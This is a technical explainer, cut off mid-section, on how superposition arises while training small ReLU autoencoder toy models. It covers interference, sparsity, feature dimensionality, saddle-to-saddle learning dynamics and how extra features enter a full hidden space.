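# How superposition forms during the training of toy models

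## The toy model and the terms needed to follow its training

Superposition occurs when a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a horizontal edge in an image or a mention of a particular person in a text. A layer's dimensions are the numbers it can use to describe the input. A layer with three dimensions can store three features without interference, but a fourth has to overlap with the others. Under some conditions, training produces this overlap anyway. Superposition interests researchers mainly as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and so make it hard to work out what a network computes.

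Superposition is difficult to demonstrate in a large network because nobody has a list of the network's true features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by building a network small enough to inspect completely and training it on artificial data whose features they had chosen in advance.

### The model, its data and its loss

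An input to the toy model is a list of c numbers, x = (x_1, …, x_c), one for each feature. A matrix W with r rows and c columns, where r is smaller than c, turns this list into a shorter one, the hidden vector h = Wx. The transpose Wᵀ turns h back into c numbers. The model then adds a constant b_i to each of them, called the bias, and replaces every negative result with zero. This last operation goes by the name ReLU. Altogether:

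f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

A network trained to reproduce its input through a bottleneck like this is an autoencoder. Column i of W, written W_i, is the feature vector of feature i. The hidden vector is the sum of x_i W_i over the active features. Because the model uses the same matrix to encode and decode, it also reads feature i back along the direction W_i.

The data are sparse, meaning that most entries of x are zero. Feature i is active with probability p_i, independently of the others, and an active feature takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The sparsity reflects the fact that most features are absent from any given real input. For example, most patches of an image contain no dog's head. Elhage and colleagues call the choice of a uniform distribution arbitrary.

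Training lowers a squared-error loss, averaged over inputs:

L = average of Σ_i I_i (x_i − f(x)_i)²

The importance weight I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts. Many experiments set every I_i to 1 and give all features the same p, so the features differ only in the model's random starting weights.

The letters c for the number of features, r for hidden dimensions and n for training examples come from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023). Elhage and colleagues used n for the number of features and m for hidden dimensions, so n means something different in each paper.

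### Interference, and what removes it

The smallest interesting case has c = 3 and r = 2, which gives three feature vectors in a plane. In one arrangement, each vector has length 1 and the vectors are 120° apart. Every pair then has the inner product W_i·W_j = −1/2, so an active feature adds −1/2 of its own value to the output of each of the other two. This false signal is called interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement as a worked example. When the biases are zero and active features have the value 1, the arrangement behaves as follows.

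| Input x | WᵀWx | Output after ReLU | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 1/2 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

The model reconstructs a single active feature exactly, because the interference is negative and ReLU sets it to zero. Without ReLU, the first row would have an error of 1/2. When two features are active together, each reduces the other's output, and ReLU cannot correct this because those outputs should be positive. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the hidden vector is zero, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

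Some interference is positive, and a negative bias can remove it. Five unit vectors in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, are 72° from their neighbours, and cos 72° is about 0.31. A feature with value 1 therefore makes each neighbour appear active at 0.31. A bias of −0.31 on every output removes this interference, but it also reduces the true signal from 1 to 0.69. Trained models compromise with a negative bias and feature vectors somewhat longer than 1, which make up for the loss.

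### Why sparsity makes the bargain worthwhile

Take ReLU away and the bargain is always a bad one. For the linear version of the model, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier analysis of linear networks to show that the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i·W_j)²

The first sum shrinks as the features' vectors approach length 1, and the second grows as those vectors overlap. The linear model never lowers its loss by storing more than r features, so it keeps the r most important ones at right angles and drops the rest.

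With ReLU in place, whether features should share a dimension depends on how often they are active together. Shi and colleagues work out the case of two features in one dimension, each on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). If the model stores one and outputs zero for the other, it errs whenever the dropped feature is on, so its expected loss is p. If it stores both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), it errs only when both are on, but then gets both wrong, so its expected loss is 2p². Sharing is better when p is below 1/2. If the model can also use its bias to output the average value of a dropped feature, the expected loss from dropping it falls to p(1 − p) and the threshold to 1/3. For the toy model's own data, with values uniform on [0, 1], the same comparison gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4 for dropping and p²/3 for sharing, and a threshold of 4/7. In every variant,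 sharing has a loss proportional to p² because it causes errors only when both features are on, while the loss from dropping a feature also has a term in p because an error occurs whenever that feature is on.

The same contrast holds at a much larger scale. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model with c = 10,000 equally important features and varied E, the average number active in one input. Leaving features out adds a loss proportional to E/c. Storing all of them adds a loss of roughly E² log(c/E)/(rc), which grows almost with the square of E but falls as the hidden layer widens. The two losses become comparable when r is around E log(c/E). Well above that width every feature gets a vector, but below it training splits the features into a group with sizeable vectors and a group with vectors close to zero, even though the features are statistically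 identical. The stored group still outnumbered the dimensions in all of these runs, so the narrow models were in superposition too.

Elhage and colleagues trained small models with five features of unequal importance and two hidden dimensions. When the data was dense, the model represented only the two most important features, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model represented four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the model represented all five, with their vectors arranged in a pentagon.

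### The high-sparsity limit

As p shrinks, inputs with two or more active features become so rare that inputs with one or none decide the loss. An empty input penalizes only positive biases. An input in which feature i alone is active, with the value x_i, contributes

I_i (x_i − ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_i·W_j x_i + b_j)²

The first term measures how well the model reconstructs the active feature, and the second adds up the false signals on the inactive ones. The pair adds nothing to the second term when W_i·W_j and b_j are both zero or negative. Training therefore favours vectors at obtuse angles, where interference is negative. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to the Thomson problem of how repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere.

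Chen and colleagues study the high-sparsity limit, where every input has exactly one active feature, picked at random from the c available, with a value uniform on [0, 1] and all importances equal. In this limit they can write an exact formula for the population loss, which is the average loss over all possible inputs. An actual training run often uses only n sampled inputs. The limit also excludes the cases in the lower rows of the table above, where more than one feature is active, so results proved in it need checking before anyone applies them to features that occur together.

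### Feature dimensionality

Looking at arrows works in two or three dimensions. For larger models Elhage and colleagues defined a number for each feature, the share of a hidden dimension that it has to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, i included. The denominator measures how much of everything stored lies along the direction of feature i. For vectors of length 1:

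- a feature at right angles to all others has D = 1/1 = 1;
- a member of an antipodal pair, two features in opposite directions, has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2;
- a corner of the triangle has D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

The D_i of the three corners add up to 2, the number of dimensions they occupy, and those of the pair add up to 1. The D_i can never add up to more than r, a bound that Shi and colleagues take from a parallel line of work where the same quantity is called capacity. D_i describes only the geometry, not how accurately the model reads a feature back.

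Dimensionalities are the main evidence that trained arrangements are orderly. In models with c = 400 and r = 30, Elhage and colleagues found that the values cluster at a few fractions as the sparsity varies, among them 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3 (triangles), 1/2 (antipodal pairs) and 2/5 (pentagons). These shapes sit in mutually perpendicular parts of the hidden space. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) ran 3,200 trainings with c = 1,024 and r between 16 and 512, and found that the D_i add up to approximately r throughout. They also proved that if the sum equals r exactly, the features must fall into perpendicular groups, each spread evenly over its own subspace. For example, when r = 3, a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair along the third axis give 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

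When c is far larger than r, the sum alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Random vectors of length 1 would already reach about 15.8 out of 16 at the narrow end of that sweep, but only about 342 out of 512 at the wide end, so a full sum points to real order only at the wide end. The clustering at particular fractions is less likely to arise by chance. It may still be peculiar to this model, as Elhage and colleagues suspected of their own result. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) likewise finds that learned weights resemble perfectly even arrangements only in certain cases.

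### Training as movement on a surface

A toy model with c features and r hidden dimensions has rc + c adjustable numbers, nine for the triangle. Each setting of these numbers has a loss, and one can picture the loss as the height of a landscape above the space of settings. The gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

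Here w stands for all the weights and biases, and η is the step size, or learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step, which adds noise. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, which is the smooth path that gradient descent follows in the limit of very small steps.

At a critical point the gradient is zero, so gradient flow that starts exactly there never leaves. The point is a local minimum if the loss rises in every direction, and a saddle if it rises in some directions and falls in others. A standard example of a saddle, from Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, is the origin of the surface u² − v², which is a minimum along u and a maximum along v. In the toy model, critical points come in families, because rotating all the feature vectors together leaves WᵀW, and so every output,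 unchanged.

The toy model has a saddle close to where training usually begins, at the point where W is zero and each bias equals the average value of its feature. The gradient is zero there, since W enters the model only through the product WᵀW. The loss rises if a bias moves away from that average, and falls if any feature vector starts to grow.

Saddles slow training but don't stop it. On the surface u² − v², gradient flow doubles the distance v from the ridge top at regular intervals. Halfway through the time v takes to grow from 0.001 to 1, it has reached only about 0.03, and the loss has fallen by only a thousandth of its total drop over that period. A plot of loss against time therefore shows a plateau followed by a sudden fall. Plateaus can also have other causes. For example, a ReLU output stuck at zero for every input passes no gradient back, so the surface there is flat.

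In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) attribute alternating plateaus and drops in the loss of several kinds of network to training paths that pass near one saddle after another. The same networks can also train smoothly from different starting weights. Chen and colleagues observe the plateaus and drops in the toy model, and call each move from near one critical point to near another a dynamical transition. With two hidden dimensions, many of these critical points are regular polygons.

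Elhage and colleagues focused on finished models and discussed training only briefly, leaving a detailed investigation to later work. Finished models arrange their features in an orderly way, yet their weights start out random, and gradient descent follows only the slope of the loss at the current weights. It remained unclear how training gets from random weights to an orderly arrangement, and what determines where it pauses on the way.

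## The early phase: a linear solution and the order in which features are learned

Toy models usually start training with small random weights, close to the saddle at W = 0. Near that saddle the ReLU has almost no effect, so the model trains like a linear network. Theorists can calculate which features such a model learns first and how long each one takes.

### Why the ReLU model starts out linear

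Before the ReLU, output i has the value

z_i = Σ_j (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i

The ReLU changes nothing as long as z_i is positive. If the feature vectors start with lengths of about 0.01, the products W_i·W_j are at most about 0.0001, so the sign of z_i depends almost entirely on the bias. With W this small, each output is close to b_i for every input, and gradient flow moves the bias according to

db_i/dt = 2 I_i (m_i − b_i)

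where m_i is the mean of feature i, which is p/2 in the toy model's data. A bias that starts at zero first has to get off the ReLU's kink. It does so because an input with only feature i active makes z_i slightly positive, while the output is far too small, so the gradient raises the bias. Once the bias exceeds the tiny products W_i·W_j, every output is on for every input, and the bias closes most of its distance to the mean within 1/(2I_i) units of time. (One unit of time is 1/η steps, or 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.) A bias that starts well below zero can leave its output stuck at zero.

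Traces of this stage remain in finished models. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with c = 20, r = 5 and importances falling as 0.7^i. In a run that ended in a linear-looking solution, the five most important features had biases of zero, while each of the other fifteen had a bias equal to the feature's expected value. At some of the critical points that Chen and colleagues found, certain features without a vector also have a bias equal to their mean, which is 1/(2c) in the high-sparsity limit.

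### How fast a feature vector grows

While every output is on, the model computes WᵀWx + b. For a given W, the best bias is b_i = m_i − Σ_j (W_i·W_j) m_j. The biases adjust several times faster than the vectors grow, so one can treat them as always being at this best value. The means then drop out of the loss and only the variances v_i remain. For independent features,

L = Σ_i I_i v_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_i v_j (W_i·W_j)²

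This is the linear loss from before, with the variances written out. Now suppose that the feature vectors are orthogonal. Every term of the second sum is the square of something that equals zero, so the sum contributes nothing to the gradient either. Gradient flow on the first sum gives

dW_i/dt = 4 I_i v_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²) W_i

Each vector changes its length but not its direction, so orthogonal vectors stay orthogonal. With s_i = ‖W_i‖², the chain rule gives ds_i/dt = 2 W_i·dW_i/dt, and therefore

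ds_i/dt = 8 I_i v_i s_i (1 − s_i)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a fixed capacity. While s_i is small it grows exponentially at the rate 8 I_i v_i, and it levels off as it approaches 1. If it starts at s₀, its value at time t is

s_i(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − s₀)/s₀) e^(−8 I_i v_i t))

and it reaches one half at

t = ln((1 − s₀)/s₀) / (8 I_i v_i)

For example, two features of importance 1 could have variances of 0.03 and 0.015, which in the toy model's data means they are active in about 9.7% and 4.7% of inputs. If both start at s₀ = 0.0001, the first reaches one half at time ln(9,999)/0.24, or about 38, and the second at ln(9,999)/0.12, or about 77.

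| Time | s, variance 0.03 | s, variance 0.015 | Loss from both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| 38.4 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 55 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.013 |
| 76.8 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | below 0.0001 |

The loss barely moves for the first 20 units of time, although the first vector's squared length grows more than a hundredfold over that period. Around time 55, the loss falls more slowly again but does not level off completely. Smaller starting weights make this second pause flatter. If s₀ is 10⁻⁸, the two half-way times double to about 77 and 154, but the rises from 10% to 90% still take 18 and 37 units. The first feature is then 90% complete at time 86, and the second does not reach 10% until about 135.

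Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived a law of this form for linear networks with separate encoding and decoding weights. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes. The learned size u of a mode with strength σ grows according to du/dt = 2u(σ − u)/τ, where τ sets the unit of time, so learning the mode takes time proportional to 1/σ. The strength sets both the speed and the final size of a mode, whereas in the toy model every stored feature has the same target length, 1, and its variance and importance affect only the speed.

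### The assumption of orthogonality

Random starting vectors are nearly orthogonal when r is large, but not when r is 2. This matters because the formula from Saxe and colleagues is exact only if the modes start out orthogonal. In their simulations from small random weights, the formula was still a good approximation, though competition between modes caused some delay. A nonlinear network with tanh units followed similar curves on the same task, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this probably depends on the problem.

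In the toy model, the delay comes from the second sum of the loss. Suppose feature 1, with variance 0.03, already has a vector of length 1, and feature 2, with variance 0.015, still has a tiny one. If both have importance 1, the part of W_2 perpendicular to W_1 grows at the rate 4v_2 = 0.06. The part parallel to W_1 changes at the rate 2(v_2 − v_1) = −0.03, so it shrinks. After 30 units of time, the ratio of the parallel part to the perpendicular part has fallen to about 7% of its initial value. Training thus produces the orthogonality that the formula assumes, as long as a free dimension is left. If half of the squared length of W_2 initially lies along W_1, losing it delays feature 2 by ln 2/(8 × 0.015), or about 6 units.

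Once r features fill all the dimensions, another feature has no perpendicular direction to grow in. If it has the same importance as the stored features but a lower variance, its vector shrinks in every direction. This is why the linear model eventually drops all but the r strongest features, even though all the vectors grow at first.

### Frequency, importance, correlation and ties

Features are learned in decreasing order of I_i v_i, the product of importance and variance. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniform on [0, 1], its variance is v = p/3 − p²/4, which is close to p/3 when the feature is rare. A rare feature that appears twice as often grows about twice as fast, as does one with twice the importance. The variance peaks at 1/9 when p = 2/3. Above that point, more frequent features grow more slowly, because the bias alone already does fairly well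 at predicting a feature that is nearly always active. If importances fall as 0.7^i and variances are equal, each feature takes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as long as the one before it, so the fifth takes about four times as long as the first.

When features are correlated, the linear model learns principal components, the uncorrelated combinations of features along which the data vary most, instead of learning each feature separately. Suppose three features are always active together, with probability p, and have independent values. For small p, their sum, scaled to unit length, has a variance of about 5p/6, while the differences between them have a variance of about p/12. The sum grows ten times faster, so the three feature vectors first come to point the same way and separate later.

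Elhage and colleagues saw something like this in a model with r = 3 and two sets of three correlated features. The model first learned a linear principal-component solution, then moved to a better nonlinear one. They thought the mechanism was probably the one behind an earlier theorem that two-layer networks first learn a linear approximation to their task, but noted that their data did not quite satisfy the theorem's conditions. This is direct evidence for a linear phase in the toy model, but they looked only briefly at a few training paths and did not test the growth law.

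If all features have the same importance and variance, the growth law gives them the same growth rate, and they differ only in their initialization. While the vectors are small, the ratio between any two of their lengths therefore stays at its initial value. With I_i = 1, the linear loss is v times the sum of the squared entries of 1 − WᵀW (where 1 is the identity matrix), and gradient flow changes the singular values of W but not its singular vectors. WᵀW ends up as the projection onto an r-dimensional subspace of feature space, which the starting weights alone determine. The s_i of all features then add up to r. With c = 6 and r = 2 they average 1/3, so the typical feature is only partly stored. Every such subspace gives the same loss, v(c − r).

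The high-sparsity limit departs slightly from this picture because exactly one feature is active in each input, which makes the features weakly anticorrelated. The inputs have a variance of 1/(12c) along the direction in which all features rise together and 1/(3c) along every perpendicular direction. The sum of all the feature vectors therefore grows at a quarter of the exponential rate of the other combinations. By the time those have grown a thousandfold, the sum has grown less than sixfold, and the vectors are nearly balanced around the origin. Many irregular arrangements are balanced in this way, as are the corners of a regular polygon.

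### A chain of saddles

Saddle points in the loss explain the plateaus of the linear model. When all importances are 1 and all variances are different, the model at every critical point stores at most r features with orthogonal vectors of length 1 and gives every other feature a zero vector. With c = 6 and r = 2, there are 22 possible sets of stored features: one empty, six with a single feature and fifteen with two. The loss at each critical point is the sum of the variances of the missing features. Only the set of the two features with the highest variance is a minimum. The other 21 are saddles, because the loss falls if the model adds a feature or swaps a stored one for one with higher variance.

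Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that linear networks with one hidden layer have this kind of landscape, and that every local minimum in it is global. Gradient descent from tiny weights passes close to only a few of the saddles. It starts near the saddle with no features, then approaches the one with only the strongest feature, then the one with the two strongest, and so on until it has stored r features. Saxe and colleagues worked out the timing of these steps in 2013.

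Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, named the process and extended it to linear networks with many layers. They showed that the size of the starting weights determines whether it happens. If the variance of the random starting weights shrinks more slowly than one over the width as the hidden layers widen, the network starts very close to a global minimum and far from any saddle. If the variance shrinks faster, the network starts close to a saddle and far from any minimum. In the limit of very small weights, they proved that the network leaves the saddle at the origin along a path on which every weight matrix has rank one, meaning that it uses a single direction. The proof assumes that the strongest direction of the gradient at the origin is unique, and for networks of more than three layers it guarantees this outcome only with probability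 at least one half.

Jacot and colleagues only conjectured the remaining steps, from the rank-one saddle to saddles of higher rank. To support the conjecture, they trained a four-layer network with hidden layers of width 100 to fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3 from some of its entries. The loss plateaued three times, once for each saddle along the way.

The starting size also sets the length of the first plateau. In the toy model, s₀ is proportional to the square of the initial vector length ε, so the plateau lasts about ln(1/ε)/(4 I_i v_i). Halving the initial lengths adds only about 6 units of time for a feature with a variance of 0.03. The dependence is logarithmic because W appears twice in WᵀW, which makes the early growth exponential.

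In 2023, Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz extended the idea beyond linear networks by studying targets that depend nonlinearly on a few combinations of the inputs. According to Chen and colleagues, who compare these results with their own, SGD also moves from saddle to saddle in this setting and fits increasingly complex functions, although the proof covers only certain input distributions.

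### Extensions to nonlinear networks

In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues give a common account for linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. They measure a solution's complexity by the number of units it needs, where a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, depending on the network.

Any critical point of a narrow network yields critical points of a wider one that compute the same function. The simplest way to construct one is to add a unit whose weights are all zero. Another is to copy a unit and split its outgoing weight between the original and the copy. The best solution for a one-unit network therefore corresponds to a critical point, usually a saddle, in every larger network of the same kind.

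The second step connects these points. Some sets of weights are invariant manifolds, so gradient flow that starts on them never leaves. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and a unit with zero weights stays at zero. On such a set, a wide network behaves like a narrow one. A path can therefore leave a saddle that uses h units, stay on a manifold with h + 1 effective units, and arrive at a saddle that uses h + 1 units.

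The third step explains why training from small random weights comes near these paths. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms. If a unit's response is linear in its incoming weights, the weights grow exponentially at first, at a rate that depends on the direction in the data. Weights along the strongest direction outgrow the others in all units at once. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the weights along this direction reach a size of order one, the rest are only of order ε^(1 − ρ), where ε is the initial size and ρ is the strength of the next direction divided by that of the strongest. In the table's example, the initial length is 0.01 and ρ is 1/2, which gives a length of 0.1 and a squared length of 0.01, matching the value for the weaker feature at time 38.4.

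If the response is quadratic in the incoming weights, as in a simplified form of attention, the initialization separates the units instead. The simplest case is dv/dt = v², in which larger weights grow disproportionately fast. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still at about 0.08. Under exponential growth at equal rates, the first would stay 11% larger than the second.

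The two mechanisms respond differently to the data. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on tasks with three directions and varied how unequal their strengths were. When the strengths were equal, the linear network learned every direction at once, so it had an initial plateau but no later ones. The attention model's plateaus became shorter but did not vanish. Adding units also shortened them, but had little effect on the linear network.

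The account also fails in some cases. Networks with large random weights start too far from the invariant manifolds. Small tanh networks do develop rank-one weights at first, because tanh is nearly linear around zero, but rank-one weights are not an invariant manifold for tanh, so there is no path to lead the network to the next saddle. The proofs about timing cover the early growth in two-layer networks, and the argument for later transitions is partly heuristic. It is unknown whether the list of critical points is complete, or whether particular data can create others.

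In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study the first escape from the origin in deep networks with ReLUs between the layers. They prove that along the fastest escape path, the weights of the deeper layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value exceeds the others by a factor that grows like the fourth root of ℓ. The early layers can have higher rank, and they construct a dataset for which the first weight matrix has rank two. They conjecture that a sequence of saddles follows, but they prove results only for the first escape.

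Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how long a network takes to escape a saddle when only some layers start with small weights of size ε. With one small layer, the time does not depend on ε. With two it grows like ln(1/ε), and with three like 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the escape time with two small layers and multiplies it by 100 with three. The total number of layers changes only the constants. The theory covers single-output networks with smooth activation functions that pass through zero with a positive slope. In that setting, a target built from several features produces one joint escape rather than a separate one for each feature.

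All of these results assume ordinary gradient descent. Muon, an optimizer now common for training language models, rescales each update so that it moves the weights equally far along every direction of the gradient. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version on two-layer linear networks. Gradient descent learns the components one at a time, strongest first, whereas the simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed and finishes the weakest first because they need to grow the least. In the linear toy model, every stored feature has the same target length, so under the simplified Muon, orthogonal feature vectors of equal starting length would all finish together.

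Dragutinović and colleagues also tested a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits in which the position of one bright pixel revealed the correct label. The network relied on the digit alone for much longer with SGD than with Muon. The order of learning therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the loss surface. It can also depend on the architecture. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports that a fixed random embedding makes a network learn its features in parallel.

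### How much of the theory applies to the toy model

| Assumption | Does the toy model meet it? |
| --- | --- |
| Each hidden unit responds linearly to its incoming weights | Yes |
| Incoming and outgoing weights are separate | No, they are the same matrix |
| The output is linear | Only while every output is on |
| Training starts from small weights | In some experiments |
| Directions in the data have different strengths | Only if the features differ or are correlated |
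| The activation function is smooth and there is one output | No |

The shared matrix matters little for the first two steps of the argument by Zhang and colleagues. A hidden unit of the toy model is a row of W. If a row is zero, its gradient is also zero, because the row enters the output only through products of its own entries. The row therefore stays at zero, and adding a zero row to a critical point of the model with r − 1 hidden dimensions gives a critical point of the model with r. Rotating the hidden space doesn't change the output, so the same holds for any W whose feature vectors fail to span all r dimensions. For example, when r = 2, feature vectors that all lie on one line stay on that line. This is true whether or not the outputs are on.

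The assumption about starting weights does not hold in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They started one set of runs from a 4-gon with added noise of standard deviation 0.01, to reach high-loss critical points quickly, and another from samples of the Bayesian posterior. Neither set starts near the saddle at W = 0, so these experiments don't test the early phase.

Many toy-model experiments use equal features, which removes the differences in strength that would separate the learning steps. The theory then predicts a single early plateau, after which the model begins to use all r dimensions together. The same holds in the high-sparsity limit, because c − 1 of the c directions are equally strong. The proof by Jacot and colleagues does not apply to equal features, because it requires a single strongest direction.

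More basically, the number of effective units can never exceed r, so with two hidden dimensions it can only rise from 0 to 1 to 2. A square, a pentagon and a hexagon of feature vectors all use two dimensions, so the number is 2 for all three. The theory of increasing rank may explain how the toy model fills its hidden space, but it cannot explain how more and more features come to share that space. Whether the plateaus at polygons are saddles is a separate question.

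### How the linear phase ends

The linear description fails as soon as interference pushes an output below zero. If feature j is the only active one, this happens to output i when

−W_i·W_j x_j > b_i

Inputs with x_j close to 1 cross this threshold first. The threshold is low in sparse data because the bias is near the mean, p/2, which is small.

In the triangle example, three equally frequent features have vectors of squared length s, so each product W_i·W_j is −s/2. The best bias in the linear model stays at p/2 throughout because the three vectors balance. The condition for x_j = 1 therefore becomes s > p. If each feature is active in 10% of inputs, the linear phase ends when s reaches 0.1, a vector length of about 0.32. A purely linear model would have continued to s = 2/3. At p = 0.01, the phase ends at a length of 0.1, and a model that starts with longer vectors has essentially no linear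 phase. Exactly orthogonal vectors never meet the condition because they don't interfere.

From then on, the ReLU removes the negative interference for the affected inputs. This also removes the push that would have turned W_i and W_j back towards a right angle, so the two vectors can grow while pointing partly away from each other.

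## How features beyond the number of dimensions enter, and the jumps that follow

During the linear phase, the model can fill r dimensions but never stores more than r features in full. It begins to store additional features once the ReLU starts to remove negative interference. The smallest case that shows this has two features and one hidden dimension, so its whole loss surface can be plotted over a plane.

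### Two features in one dimension

With c = 2 and r = 1, the matrix W is just a pair of numbers (w_1, w_2). Leave out the biases, and let every input have exactly one active feature, equally often feature 1 and feature 2, with a value x drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. When feature 1 is active, the outputs should be x and 0. The model produces w_1²x and ReLU(w_1w_2x), which gives a squared error of

x²(1 − w_1²)² + x²w_1²w_2² if the weights have the same sign,

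x²(1 − w_1²)² if their signs differ.

The second term disappears in the second case because the interference is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Feature 2 contributes the same expressions with the weights exchanged. Averaging over both features and over x gives a loss of 1/6 times

(1 − w_1²)² + (1 − w_2²)² + 2w_1²w_2² = (w_1² + w_2² − 1)² + 1 (same sign),

(1 − w_1²)² + (1 − w_2²)² (opposite signs).

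The losses quoted for this example leave out the factor 1/6.

If the signs agree, the loss depends only on w_1² + w_2². Gradient flow then scales both weights without changing their ratio, and stops where w_1² + w_2² = 1. These end points form a quarter circle, a flat valley at loss 1. The ReLU has no effect here, so a linear model could also reach every point on it. If the signs differ, neither weight affects the other. Each grows to length 1, and the two weights end as an antipodal pair with loss 0.

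| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.01, 0.01) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (0.02, 0.01) | (0.89, 0.45) | (0.8, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2) | 1 |
| (0.02, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| (0.02, −0.01) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Moving along the valley shifts error from one feature to the other without changing the total. The valley is also the simpler of the two end states, as measured by the local learning coefficient, because the weights can move along it freely. Random starting weights have the same sign half the time, so under exact gradient flow half of all runs would end at loss 1.

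Elhage and colleagues trained the version of this model with biases and independent features. They varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of feature 2, which ranged from a tenth to ten times that of feature 1. The results fell into three regions with sharp borders. The model used its one dimension for feature 1 alone, for feature 2 alone, or for both as an antipodal pair. The borders resembled those they calculated by comparing the losses of W = (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). They trained ten models for each setting and discarded the one with the highest loss before averaging, so their diagram of the results may leave out some runs that got stuck.

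### Ways out of the valley

The loss can fall below its value in the valley only from the valley's ends. If w_1 = 1, the loss is 1 + w_2⁴ for positive w_2 and (1 − w_2²)² for negative w_2. Both expressions have zero slope at w_2 = 0, but the loss decreases as w_2 becomes negative, so the point (1, 0) is a saddle.

A run that starts at (0.02, −0.000001) passes close to it. First w_1 grows quickly, and the loss falls from 2 to 1 around time 6, where one unit of time is again 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. From about time 8 to time 17, the loss barely changes while w_2 grows exponentially from its tiny starting value. Around time 21, the loss falls again, from 1 to 0. The model now stores two features instead of one, still in a single hidden dimension.

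Noise in training determines whether a run that has settled inside the valley can reach this exit. Let θ be the angle between the w_1 axis and the line from the origin to the current weights. If SGD trains on one example at a time, a step turns the weights by η x² sin 2θ, towards (1, 0) if feature 1 is active and towards (0, 1) if feature 2 is active. The weights therefore wander along the valley. At a learning rate of 0.01, a typical step from the middle is about 0.0045 radians. Reaching one end would take roughly 30,000 random steps of that size, but it actually takes longer because the steps shrink near the ends.

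Even then, plain SGD with small steps does not move w_2 across zero. For every input, the gradient with respect to w_2 contains w_2 as a factor, so each step multiplies w_2 by a positive number and its sign never changes. Noise added directly to the weights could move it across. The Adam optimizer could too, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so its steps need not shrink along with w_2.

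Trained biases change the surface more thoroughly. At (1, 0), the best bias for output 2 is 1/4, the mean of feature 2. The loss there falls to 0.625 but stays at 1 in the middle of the valley, so the valley is no longer level. The gradient at (1, 0) is no longer zero either. The bias makes the model output 1/4 for feature 2 even when feature 1 is on and feature 2 is certainly off. A slightly negative w_2 lowers the output on exactly those inputs, so gradient descent pushes w_2 through zero towards the antipodal pair. This push depends on exactly one feature being active. If the features were independent, an active feature 1 would carry no information about feature 2, and the push at w_2 = 0 would vanish. The two-feature model without biases thus illustrates how a run can get stuck and escape, but other toy models may not have its flat valley.

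### Entering a full hidden space

A similar calculation covers any number of dimensions. Suppose r independent features, each active with probability p, already have orthogonal vectors of length 1 and biases of zero. Another feature with the same p and importance 1 has only a bias, equal to its mean. Giving this feature a vector of small length ε, pointing opposite one of the stored vectors, changes two outputs.

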